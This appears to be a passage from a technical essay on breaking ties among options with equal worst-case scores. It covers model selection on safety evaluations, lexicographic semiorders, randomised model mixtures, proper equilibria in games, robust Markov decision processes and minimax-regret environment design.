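Leximin, the average and refusals-first chose three different candidates when only exact ties counted. With the band they all choose T, so allowing a one-point drop in the worst-case score removes most of the disagreement about how to break ties. However, the band only moves the cut-off, and T would be excluded again if it had scored 58.9 on jailbreaks. A developer could base the width on the standard error of the difference instead of choosing it after seeing which candidate benefits. For P and T, that standard error is about 4.9 points if each was tested on its own 200 items, and typically nearer 3.5 if both were tested on the same ones.

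Measurement error can justify a stricter rule as well as a more lenient one. The band keeps T as a candidate because T's shortfall may be due to chance. The high-confidence safety test rejects a model unless the evidence shows that it is safe. A developer could use the safety test to decide which candidates are acceptable, and then use a band to choose among them.

### Cycles when candidates are compared in pairs

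Suppose a developer ranks jailbreak resistance first and helpfulness second, and treats jailbreak scores as equal if they are no more than one point apart. Three new candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Jailbreak resistance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 |
| B | 60.8 | 80 |
| C | 61.6 | 70 |

A and B are within a point of each other on jailbreaks, so A wins on helpfulness. B and C are also within a point, so B wins on helpfulness. But C leads A by 1.6 points on jailbreaks, so C beats A. Each candidate beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no best candidate.

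The psychologist Amos Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he gives the example of an employer who prefers the more intelligent applicant but, because test scores are unreliable, looks at experience when two scores are within three points. If a developer compares candidates one pair at a time, the order of comparisons determines the winner. C wins if the developer starts with A and B, A wins if the developer starts with B and C, and B wins if the developer starts with A and C.

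A developer could run into this problem without comparing all three models at once. If C is the current model, B can replace it because B is more helpful and within a point on jailbreaks. Later, A can replace B for the same reason, even though the developer would not have accepted A as a direct replacement for C. After ten such steps, jailbreak resistance could be almost ten points lower. Tversky describes a car buyer who adds one accessory after another because each seems cheap. He ends up paying $504 more than the basic price, an increase he would have refused if it had come all at once.

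Tversky also found these cycles in experiments where students chose between gambles and between college applicants. He doubted that the cycles were necessarily irrational, since a simple rule saves effort and usually gives a good answer. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that nobody has yet shown unambiguously that individuals have intransitive preferences, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on how people behave.

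He proved a more general theorem about rules that convert the difference between two candidates on each evaluation into an advantage or disadvantage, then add these up. With three or more evaluations, such a rule avoids cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, though the scores may first be put on a different scale. The rule is then equivalent to giving each candidate a total and comparing totals, as an average does. So a developer who discounts small differences smoothly, instead of ignoring those below a sharp limit, will also get cycles for some sets of scores.

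### Measuring the band from the best score

Manzini and Mariotti avoid the cycle by considering all the candidates together. At each step, the developer finds the best score among the remaining candidates and discards those that fall short of it by more than the band. Skalse and colleagues' agent chooses an action by the same steps. Commercial optimisation software also offers this procedure. AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization* describes settings for how far a solution may fall below the best value of an earlier objective.

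Among A, B and C, the best jailbreak score is 61.6, so a one-point band keeps every candidate that scores at least 60.6. This removes A, and B beats C on helpfulness. At least one candidate always remains, because each step keeps the best one.

If the developer withdraws C, the best jailbreak score falls to 60.8 and the cut-off to 59.8. A then meets the cut-off and beats B on helpfulness, so withdrawing a candidate that had lost anyway changes the winner from B to A. This violates a basic consistency condition, under which the best option in a list should remain the best when others are removed. It also lets a colleague who prefers B to A get B selected by adding C to the list.

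Rounding avoids both problems. If the developer rounds jailbreak scores to whole points before comparing them, A, B and C have 60, 61 and 62. C wins, and withdrawing A or B changes nothing. Each candidate's rounded score depends only on its own result, so there can be no cycles, and the same is true of fixed thresholds. But rounding can separate close scores while making more distant ones tie. It separates 60.4 from 60.6, which are 0.2 points apart, but makes 60.6 and 61.4 tie, although they are 0.8 points apart.

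| Version of the band | Selected from A, B and C | Selected from A and B | Guarantee it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | No winner | A | If one candidate beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third |
| Measured from the best score | B | A | Withdrawing a losing candidate doesn't change the winner |
| Rounding to whole points | C | B | Equal gaps count equally |

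No version can keep all three guarantees. If every gap of up to one point counts as a tie and every larger gap decides the comparison, the results among A, B and C are fixed and form a cycle, so whichever model is chosen from the full list loses at least one of its comparisons with the other two.

When a developer chooses once from a fixed list of candidates, measuring from the best score is the most practical version because it always produces a winner and treats equal shortfalls equally. Scores can still decline gradually over several releases if each comparison includes only the current model and its proposed replacement. The developer can prevent this by always measuring from the highest jailbreak score of any earlier release. With C's 61.6 as the reference, B could replace C, but A could not replace B.

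## Mixing tied candidates and exploiting an opponent's mistakes

Nearly all the tie-breaking rules so far end with one model in use. But R and S tie at 60 for different reasons, because R is weakest in helpfulness and S in honesty. A developer can take advantage of this by sending each request at random to one model or the other. If R answers with probability 11/16 and S with probability 5/16, the expected scores are:

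| Model | Refusals | Jailbreaks | Honesty | Helpfulness | Coding | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 80 | 75 | 78 | 60 | 76 | 60 |
| S | 85 | 62 | 60 | 95 | 96 | 60 |
| Mixture | 81.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 70.9 |

### When a mixture beats its members

If a share w of the requests goes to R, the expected jailbreak resistance is 62 + 13w and the expected helpfulness is 95 − 35w. As w grows, resistance rises and helpfulness falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at w = 33/48 = 11/16. Both are then about 70.9, and the other three scores are higher.

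All the tied models score at least 60 on every evaluation, so a mixture's expected score on an evaluation is 60 only if every model in it scores 60 there. P and Q both score 60 on jailbreaks, so mixing them doesn't raise the worst expected score. P and R have different weakest evaluations, and their best mixture raises the worst expected score to 66.7. P and S also have different weakest evaluations, but their best mixture raises it only to 61.7, because S scores only slightly higher than P on jailbreaks.

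A developer who is willing to mix models should consider all the candidates, because those outside the tied set can be useful too. A mixture of 70% R and 30% T has a lowest score of 70.2, just below that of the mixture of R and S, and scores nine points higher on honesty. With two evaluations, an even mixture of specialists scoring (100, 40) and (40, 100) would average 70 on both, although the max-min rule would reject either specialist in favour of a model scoring 60 on both.

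Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, has found the same effect. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example in which an attacker can always make either of two classifiers mislabel a data point, but any attack fails half the time if the defender picks a classifier at random. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues more generally that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one has a lower worst-case risk. Neither paper is about language models, and both results depend on the attacker not knowing which classifier will respond.

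### Whether the adversary moves before or after the draw

Suppose an adversary picks the evaluation used to judge the developer. If the developer has to name a single model first, the adversary can hold the score to 60. If the adversary has to name the evaluation first, the developer can choose the best model for it. The adversary would then name jailbreaks, where the best score is R's 75, so the developer gains 15 points by moving second.

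When both sides can randomise, this advantage disappears. The minimax theorem, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, gives the same value whichever side commits to its strategy first:

max over μ of [ min over ν of E R(μ, ν) ] = min over ν of [ max over μ of E R(μ, ν) ]

Here μ is the developer's mixture of models, ν is the adversary's mixture of evaluations, and E R is the expected score. In the example, both sides of the equation equal 70.9. The adversary's best mixture is jailbreaks with probability 35/48 and helpfulness with probability 13/48. Against this mixture, R and S both average 70.9, T averages 68.5, and P and Q average 63.3. So no mixture of the five models has a higher worst-case score than choosing R with probability 11/16 and S with probability 5/16.

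The theorem lets the adversary know the developer's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the adversary learns which model was drawn and then chooses the evaluation, a mixture with weights w(c) is worth only

Σ w(c) × [ min over i of sᵢ(c) ]

This is the average of the models' own worst-case scores. For tied models it is always 60, whatever the weights.

Drawing a model once per conversation could let an attacker find out which model is answering. If R and S have recognisably different styles, the attacker can start with a harmless question, identify the model from its reply, and choose a jailbreak that suits it. Drawing again for every message would prevent this, but the model would then sometimes change in the middle of a conversation.

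Retries are a more serious problem. Suppose each jailbreak either always works on a model or never does, so that 25% of jailbreaks work on R and 38% on S. An attacker who keeps sending the same prompt will eventually reach both models, so the prompt will succeed if it works on either one. After eight attempts, the chance of having reached S is 95%. If the two models' failures are independent, 53.5% of jailbreaks eventually succeed, and resistance drops to 46.5, compared with 62 for S alone. Resistance is at best 62, when every jailbreak that works on R also works on S. Against an attacker who keeps retrying, the mixture is therefore never safer than its weaker model and is usually less safe.

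*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) redefines an attacker's success for a related reason. An attacker can show success against a deterministic classifier by presenting a set of inputs that fool it, but the same input may fool a randomised classifier on one attempt and fail on the next, so the paper counts the results of individual submissions. A developer who tests a mixture by sending each jailbreak once would measure 70.9 and miss the effect of repeated attempts.

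A mixture can also break a guarantee that the developer has made to a user. The 70.9 for helpfulness is an average over many requests, but a person with one important question has an 11/16 chance of getting the model that scores 60. If the developer has promised that every answer will come from a model with at least 65 on each evaluation, neither R nor S qualifies. Choosing the model at random may be fair to users, but it doesn't improve the answer an unlucky user gets. Mixing makes most sense when benefits and harms add up over many separate requests and nobody gains much from repeating a request.

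### Dresher's procedure

Similar ties occur in zero-sum games. The value of such a game is the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee, and many strategies may guarantee it. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player has infinitely many optimal strategies. All of them lose an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand against an opponent who plays optimally, but they can earn different amounts against one who plays badly.

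Suppose a player chooses between strategies a and b while the opponent chooses a column:

| Strategy | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a with probability 2/5, b with 3/5 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The opponent's best choice is column 1, where the player gets 0 with either strategy. The value of the game is 0, and a, b and all their mixtures guarantee it. The choice between them matters only if the opponent mistakenly plays column 2 or 3. The two strategies tie again on their worst payoff in those columns, which is 1 for each. If the player uses a with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 3p in column 2 and 3 − 2p in column 3. These are equal at p = 2/5, which gives the player an expected payoff of 2.2 whichever mistake the opponent makes.

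The mathematician Melvin Dresher turned this idea into a general procedure, which Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, present as follows:

1. Find all the strategies that secure the value of the game.
2. Stop if they all earn the same against every choice the opponent could make.
3. Otherwise, keep only the opponent's mistakes, which are the choices against which some strategy from step 1 earns more than the value.
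4. Among the strategies from step 1, find those with the best worst case against these mistakes, and return to step 2 with the smaller game.

Like leximin, the procedure protects the worst case before it improves anything else. But duplicating a column doesn't change the result, because the procedure keeps or discards both copies together. For the five models, it would stop after one round because 11/16 R and 5/16 S is the only mixture that secures 70.9.

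### The assumption that costly mistakes are rarer

The game theorist Eric van Damme proved that applying Dresher's procedure to each player in turn gives a proper equilibrium, a concept due to Roger Myerson. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A proper equilibrium must also make sense when players occasionally slip. According to *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026), the underlying assumption is that players are less likely to make costlier mistakes. Formally, if reply i is better than reply j against what the other player is doing, then

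p(j) ≤ ε × p(i)

where p is the probability of each reply. A proper equilibrium is what remains as ε shrinks to zero.

This assumption explains why the player should mix a and b. If the player always used a, the opponent would lose 4 by choosing column 2 but only 1 by choosing column 3. Nearly all the opponent's mistakes would be in column 3, where b earns more. If the player always used b, column 2 would be the smaller mistake, and a earns more there. If the player uses a with probability 2/5 and b with probability 3/5, the opponent loses 2.2 with either mistake, and so has no reason to avoid one more carefully than the other.

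In a game that Miltersen and Sørensen call "Up or Down?", the first player moves up or down and the opponent then makes a choice. The payoff is 0 if the opponent chooses correctly, but an opponent who makes a mistake loses 1 after Up and 2 after Down. Under the proper strategy, the first player chooses Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3, even though the opponent loses more from a mistake after Down. Miltersen and Sørensen explain that an opponent who expects Down every time can concentrate on avoiding mistakes there.

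The explanation depends on the opponent being able to anticipate the player's strategy. If the opponent errs with probability e after either move, Down earns 2e and the proper strategy only 4e/3. If an opponent's mistakes are split equally between columns 2 and 3, strategy a earns an average of 2.5 from them, while the mixture earns 2.2. A player who uses the proper strategy gives up some profit from careless opponents to protect against attentive ones.

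Dresher's original method lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid this by describing the set with linear constraints and solving at most two linear programs for each of the opponent's options. Games with several moves were harder because a table with a row or column for every complete plan is exponentially large. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum games in which players remember their own past moves and observations.

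### An opponent who errs and a machine that does not

Proper equilibrium allows for slips by both players, but a computer program can carry out its strategy exactly. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, therefore assume that only the opponent makes mistakes. Their solution, the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, modifies an older concept in which both players err. To compute it, they require the opponent to play every possible sequence of k moves with probability at least εᵏ, and find the machine's best strategy:

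max over x of [ min over y, with y(σ) ≥ ε^|σ| for every sequence σ, of xᵀAy ]

x and y give the probabilities of the two players' sequences of moves, A contains the payoffs, and |σ| is the number of moves in σ. The solution is the limit as ε goes to zero. Every one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so playing one doesn't reduce the machine's payoff against a perfect opponent.

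In the game with a and b, this calculation selects a. The opponent must play columns 2 and 3 with probability at least ε each, and will not play them more often because both hurt its payoff. So the machine compares the two strategies' total payoffs in those columns, which are 5 for a and 4 for b. In "Up or Down?" the calculation selects Down. The method therefore works like an average over the possible mistakes, whereas Dresher's procedure maximizes the payoff under whichever mistake helps the machine least.

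Giving mistakes equal minimum probabilities can also leave a tie unbroken. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's examples, Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may give her a second penny, which is always a mistake. If he is equally likely to do this with heads and with tails, all her guesses after a gift are equally good on average, including always guessing heads. But if she always guesses heads, she gets only one penny when Bob hides tails and gives the gift. If she guesses at random, as in the proper equilibrium, she expects a penny and a half whichever side is up.

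Farina and Sandholm's method has a computational advantage because, as ε shrinks, only the objective changes and the machine's available strategies stay the same. The program can therefore start each new calculation from the previous solution. They compared computing times for six games, including a final betting round from the match in which the poker program Libratus beat top professionals. The table shows the times for three of these games, alongside those for two older concepts in which both players can err.

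| Game | Machine's role | One-sided quasi-perfect | Two-sided quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | Player 1 | 8 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | Player 2 | 17 s | 39 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Liar's dice | Player 1 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Liar's dice | Player 2 | 28 s | 2 min | 10 min 25 s |
| Libratus endgame | Player 1 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |
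| Libratus endgame | Player 2 | 10 min 14 s | 11 min 52 s | failed |

Farina and Sandholm report a speedup of roughly four to five times over the two-sided version. The speedup was smaller for Player 2 in Leduc poker and in the endgame, where the main advantage was that the calculation finished for both players. Finding any refined strategy still took 10 to 100 times as long as finding an ordinary Nash strategy with commercial software.

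They also tested whether the refined strategies win more. To get opponents of varying skill, they ran a self-play algorithm for 10,000 rounds and collected the strategies it produced as it approached equilibrium. The refined strategies usually earned more against these opponents than Nash strategies from two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX. The gain varied widely between games. The plotted scale extends to 1% of the game's value for Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and to 500% for Player 1 in the Libratus endgame. A game's value is what a perfect player can secure, so a large percentage may be a small amount of money if the game is nearly even. In Liar's dice, a solver's strategy sometimes did better against the weaker errors, since a solver can find a good strategy by chance.

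The opponents in this test were unfinished computer strategies, whose mistakes may differ from people's. Farina and Sandholm call the test a first smoke test and say it doesn't prove a significant advantage against humans. They also warn against using the concept when the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, because it can then support threats that would hurt the player who carried them out.

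### Risking what the opponent has given away

A strategy chosen before play begins can't adapt to the mistakes a particular opponent makes. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) study repeated games, where an agent can learn from earlier rounds. They call a strategy safe if its expected total payoff is at least the game's value times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The agent needs a model of the opponent to exploit its mistakes, but the guarantee holds even if that model is wrong, for example because the opponent pretended to be weak.

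Always playing an optimal strategy is safe but limits how much the agent can gain. When the opponent makes a mistake, the agent can expect to earn more than the game's value, and it can risk this surplus in later rounds. Suppose the game with a and b has a third strategy, c, with payoffs (−2, 10, −2). Playing c in the first round would be unsafe because it could lose 2. The agent therefore plays a with probability 2/5 and b with probability 3/5, and the opponent chooses column 2. The agent now has an expected surplus of 2.2 and can safely play c. If the opponent repeats the mistake, c earns 10, compared with 4 for a. If the opponent returns to column 1, the agent loses 2 but is still 0.2 ahead in expectation. In the next round it could play c with probability at most 1/10.

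The surplus has to be the expected gain, not the actual winnings. In the first round, the agent earned 4 if it randomly drew a and 1 if it drew b, but the surplus is 2.2 either way. In a game with more luck, an agent would sometimes win even against a perfect opponent. If it then risked those winnings on an unsafe strategy, its expected total would be below the value.

In a large game such as full poker, the agent may not know the game's exact value or have an optimal strategy to start from. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), a later paper with the same title, starts from a strategy that is only close to equilibrium and guarantees the agent at least that strategy's worst-case result. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) requires only that trying to exploit an opponent doesn't make the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be. In the paper's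 poker experiments, a search method built on this standard exploited opponents more than earlier methods did and was less exploitable itself.

Other researchers set a fixed limit on the risk instead of letting it grow with the opponent's mistakes. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates how much each proposed strategy would lose to the best possible reply. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a strategy with a known worst-case value, v, and allows the agent to use any strategy x in the set

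S(ρ) = { x : W(x) ≥ v − ρ }

where W(x) is the worst-case value of x and ρ is the permitted loss. This is a tolerance band on the worst case. If the starting strategy is optimal and ρ is zero, the set contains exactly the tied max-min strategies, so the agent can exploit the opponent only through its choice among them. A larger ρ allows more exploitation, but the limit applies to each strategy separately. With ρ = 0.01 per hand, an agent could lose up to 10 units more than the starting strategy's guarantee over 1,000 hands. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the expected total can't fall below the value at all, because the agent can risk only what the opponent has already given away.

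## Policies that tie in their worst environment

Engineers often plan for the worst conditions an environment could produce, such as wind or a slippery floor, even though these conditions, unlike an opponent's moves in a zero-sum game, aren't chosen to hurt the player. Several policies can tie for the best worst-case result, and the choice among them matters whenever conditions are better than the worst.

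### Planning with uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 once for every step of delay.

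In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities P lie in some set 𝒫. A robot might slip with a probability anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, for example. If ρ(π, P) is the expected return of policy π, the designer looks for

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) ]

This is the max-min rule, with every possible P acting as an evaluation. The usual method, robust value iteration, keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state and updates it repeatedly. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty about each action is separate, the update is

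V(s) ← max over a of [ min over P of ( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example in which every policy ties. The agent starts in state 1, which pays nothing, and wants to reach state 2, which pays 1 per step. From state 1, action a₁ reaches state 2 with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and action a₂ reaches it with probability 2ξ. From state 2, the agent falls back to state 1 half the time. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

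| Policy in state 1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0 | 1.41 | 2.90 | 4.50 |
| Each action half the time | 0 | 1.97 | 3.80 | 5.51 |
| Always a₂ | 0 | 2.47 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

In the worst case, ξ = 0, the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy returns 0 and all are worst-case optimal. But always choosing a₂ gives a higher return than any other policy at every other value of ξ, so it dominates them all. (A figure caption in the paper names a₁ by mistake.)

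Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy dominates it across all of 𝒫. They prove that at least one policy is both best-effort and worst-case optimal if the uncertainty is independent between states. This result parallels Grand-Clément's theorem for a finite number of environments.

### Best case first, then slopes

The proof shows that such a policy exists but doesn't find it. For that, Abate and colleagues give an algorithm that stops as soon as a single policy remains:

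1. Find the policies with the highest return in their worst case.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest return in their best case.
3. Take any remaining policy and find its worst-case and best-case probabilities. In each state, keep the actions for which the return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. In each state, keep the actions for which the return rises slowest as the probabilities arrive at the best case. Since the returns are equal at that point, a slower rise means a higher return just before it.

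In the two-state example, the algorithm stops at step 2 because always choosing a₂ has the highest return at ξ = 0.5. Comparing the slopes would also favor a₂, since near ξ = 0 the return rises by about 33 per unit of ξ with a₂ and by 16 with a₁.

Steps 3 and 4 are there because two policies can have the same return in both extremes and differ in between. An example from Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how. An agent makes an attempt that fails with unknown probability x. One policy tries again after a failure and the other gives up. With a discount factor of 1/2, their returns from the start are:

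| Policy | x = 1 | x = 0.75 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.25 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 0 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Give up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Trying again is useless if every attempt fails and unnecessary if none does, but it helps in every other case. At x = 1, the return of the policy that tries again rises by 4/3 per unit as x falls, compared with 1 for the policy that gives up, so step 3 identifies the better policy. (Value iteration might find it at step 2, because it also optimises the action after a failure, even when no failure can occur.)

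The algorithm needs no further steps because of the form of the return. If the probabilities change in only one state, along a straight line from the worst case to the best, the return is a fraction

(a + bλ) / (c + dλ)

where λ measures the distance along the line. Two policies with equal returns and equal slopes at both ends must therefore have equal returns everywhere on the line. Abate and colleagues then prove that if one of them did better somewhere off the line, it would do worse somewhere else, so neither dominates the other. The proof requires the line to pass through the interior of the uncertainty set. If it runs along an edge, the designer moves the best-case point slightly and maximises the return there instead.

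### How the order of actions decides a tie

Ordinary software stops after step 1 and returns whichever policy it found. Abate and colleagues tested this on grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. An agent that slips stays where it is, and one that hits an obstacle goes back to the start. The agent has two actions for each direction. One has a fixed probability p of slipping, and the other has an unknown probability of at most p. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort.

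The researchers solved these grids with PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, and varied the order in which they listed the two actions. They repeated each test ten times. The table shows how often the resulting policy chose the best-effort action.

| States in the grid | Best-effort action listed first | PRISM alone | Time | With a second pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
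| 900 | in no state | 23.3% | 2.1 s | 100% | 4.0 s |
| 900 | in half the states | 62.0% | 2.1 s | 100% | 4.1 s |
| 900 | in every state | 87.4% | 2.1 s | 100% | 4.2 s |
| 10,000 | in no state | 21.2% | 48.9 s | 100% | 54.4 s |
| 10,000 | in half the states | 39.3% | 54.9 s | 100% | 61.2 s |
| 10,000 | in every state | 85.4% | 51.0 s | 100% | 56.5 s |

PRISM found a worst-case optimal policy every time, but the order of the actions in the input file largely determined which one. The second pass (step 2 of the algorithm) removed this effect. It doubled the running time with 900 states but added only about 11% with 10,000, because it searches fewer actions than the first pass.

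The researchers' own, slower program chose the best-effort action in 0%, 50.1% or 100% of 900 states, depending on the order. With this program, they also tried comparing slopes instead of running the second pass. Both methods raised the figure to 100%, but comparing slopes added only about 5% to the running time, while the second pass added 68%.

These percentages count actions and don't measure how much the agent gains. If a successful move takes 1.33 attempts on average at the worst slipping probability of 0.25 and 1.18 at the best of 0.15, the best-effort policy would save at most 12% of the steps. The designers also built a tie into every state of the grid, so the results don't show how common such ties are in practice.

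### Whether the best case should decide

Choosing by the best case is harmless in the grid, where one policy dominates all the others. When several undominated policies remain, it can favour a larger but less likely reward. Suppose an agent can try one locked door for a prize of 10, or two doors in a row for a prize of 11 that requires both to open. Each door opens with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and there is no discounting. Both routes are worth 0 in the worst case, but the two doors are worth more in the best case, 11 against 10, so step 2 selects them. If every door opens half the time, however, the average reward is 5 for one door and 2.75 for two.

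The algorithm's guarantee still holds, because neither route dominates the other. It uses the best case mainly for computational reasons, since a program that can find the worst case can also find the best. A designer who cares about typical conditions could instead average the return over the whole uncertainty set, giving some weight to every part of it. As with a list of candidates, the tied policy with the highest average is never dominated. If all opening probabilities are equally likely, this method selects the single door.

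Iancu and Trichakis needed only one scenario for their version of this test, but their argument relied on payoffs being linear in the uncertain quantities, and returns in a Markov decision process generally aren't. An average over the whole set is harder to compute, and the designer has to choose the weights. Abate and colleagues leave such weights to future work, along with policies that fall slightly short of the best worst case. Their current method excludes any policy that falls short, however slightly, just as the strict max-min rule excludes T.

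### Uncertainty shared between states

Both robust value iteration and the best-effort algorithm assume that the probabilities in one state place no restriction on those in another. This is often untrue. A drone that flies out and back in a steady wind can't face a headwind both ways, but a model with independent uncertainty allows it. The model's worst case is then worse than anything that could happen, and policies that tie in that case might not tie in a more accurate model.

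The definition of a best-effort policy still applies when uncertainty is shared, but the algorithm does not, because the formula for the return requires independence. Finding a worst-case optimal policy is also much harder. Kitamura, Ghosh and Ayoub (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that even finding a nearly optimal one can be NP-hard when 𝒫 is a finite list of possibilities, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) replaces the true uncertainty set with larger sets that are easier to handle, which gives guarantees that are valid but more conservative than necessary.

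Comparing two finished policies can be difficult even when the uncertainty is independent. Engelen and colleagues show that deciding whether one policy ever beats another by more than a given margin is coNP-hard, so again there is no efficient general method under standard assumptions. The difficulty arises when both policies rely on the same uncertain transitions. The best-effort algorithm avoids this comparison by constructing an undominated policy directly.

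### Regret in place of return

A low worst-case return may mean that the policy is bad or that the environment is hard for every policy. Regret separates the two by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the environment it is in. If U(π, θ) is the expected return of π in environment θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that environment,

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret is as small as possible. If we treat the highest score any of the five candidates gets on each evaluation as the best achievable, the largest shortfall is 16 points for T, 23 for P and Q, 30 for S and 35 for R. Minimax regret therefore selects T. P and Q still tie, so using regret changes which candidates tie but doesn't prevent ties.

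Some researchers use unsupervised environment design to train agents to minimise their largest regret. An adversary chooses levels, such as particular mazes, where the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on them. If the two reach an equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy. An adversary that minimised the agent's return would tend to choose impossible levels, but an impossible level causes no regret because the best policy fails there too.

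Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a case where this training stalls. In a T-maze, the agent must turn left or right to reach a goal that it can't see, earning 1 if it guesses correctly and −1 if it doesn't. In an ordinary maze, it earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Three policies have these regrets:

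| Policy | T-maze, goal on left | T-maze, goal on right | Ordinary maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Guesses, solves ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Guesses, fails ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The two T-mazes look identical, so no policy can do better than guess evenly between them, and none can have a largest regret below 1.0. The last two policies therefore tie, although one dominates the other. Once the agent guesses evenly, the adversary shows it only T-mazes, where its regret is highest but it has nothing left to learn, so it may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation and say that chance and the starting point of training typically determine which minimax-regret policy results.

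*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) expresses an agent's expected regret on any mix of levels as the sum of its shortfall from the best single policy for that mix and the irreducible regret that even this policy would have. The adversary sees only the sum. An agent that guesses evenly in the T-mazes has a shortfall of 0 and an irreducible regret of 1.0.

### Refining the regret game

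Beukman and colleagues propose to continue training after the first equilibrium:

1. Train the agent and the adversary to equilibrium, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every history that could occur on those levels under its current policy. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far.
3. Let the adversary choose only from the remaining levels, and train the agent's behaviour in all other histories until they reach a new equilibrium.
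4. Return to step 2 until the adversary has used every level.

They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, and they prove that every round preserves the original guarantee. The agent's regret on the earlier levels can't change because its behaviour there is fixed. On the remaining levels, its largest regret falls or stays the same, since the agent can always keep its previous policy. The largest regret over all levels therefore stays at its minimum.

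One of the paper's experiments is simple enough to solve by hand. Six levels form three pairs, and the agent can't tell the two levels of a pair apart. It has two actions, and the action that wins in one level of a pair loses in the other. In one pair, the agent wins or loses 1 in both levels. In each of the other two pairs, it wins or loses 0.7 in one level and 0.1 in the other.

The best response to the first pair is an even guess, with a regret of 1.0. In the other pairs, the agent should have a 7/8 probability of choosing the action that wins 0.7, which gives a regret of 0.175 in either level. But any probability from 2/7 upwards keeps the regret in these pairs from exceeding 1.0, so all these policies tie on worst-case regret. In the experiment, ordinary training reached the minimum regret for the first pair but not for the others, and the refined version reached it for all three.

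Minimising the largest regret afresh after every observation can increase the largest regret over the whole game. Beukman and colleagues give an example in which an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time. If it always follows the signal, it earns $98 on average in either level, and its largest regret is $2. But once the signal arrives, both levels are still possible, and either bet could be wrong, with a regret of $200. An agent that minimises its largest regret from that point therefore ignores the signal and bets at random, which raises its largest regret over the whole game to $100. The refined game avoids this problem because it changes the agent's behaviour only in histories that the earlier levels can't produce.

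### ReMiDi in mazes and simulated robots

The training method based on these rounds is called ReMiDi, for "refining minimax regret distributions". In practice it departs from the theory by running each round for a fixed time instead of waiting for an equilibrium, and by using two to four rounds in the larger experiments. It also trains a single neural network throughout and skips updates on histories that match earlier levels. Training on new levels could still change the network's behaviour on old ones, so the proof doesn't strictly cover ReMiDi.

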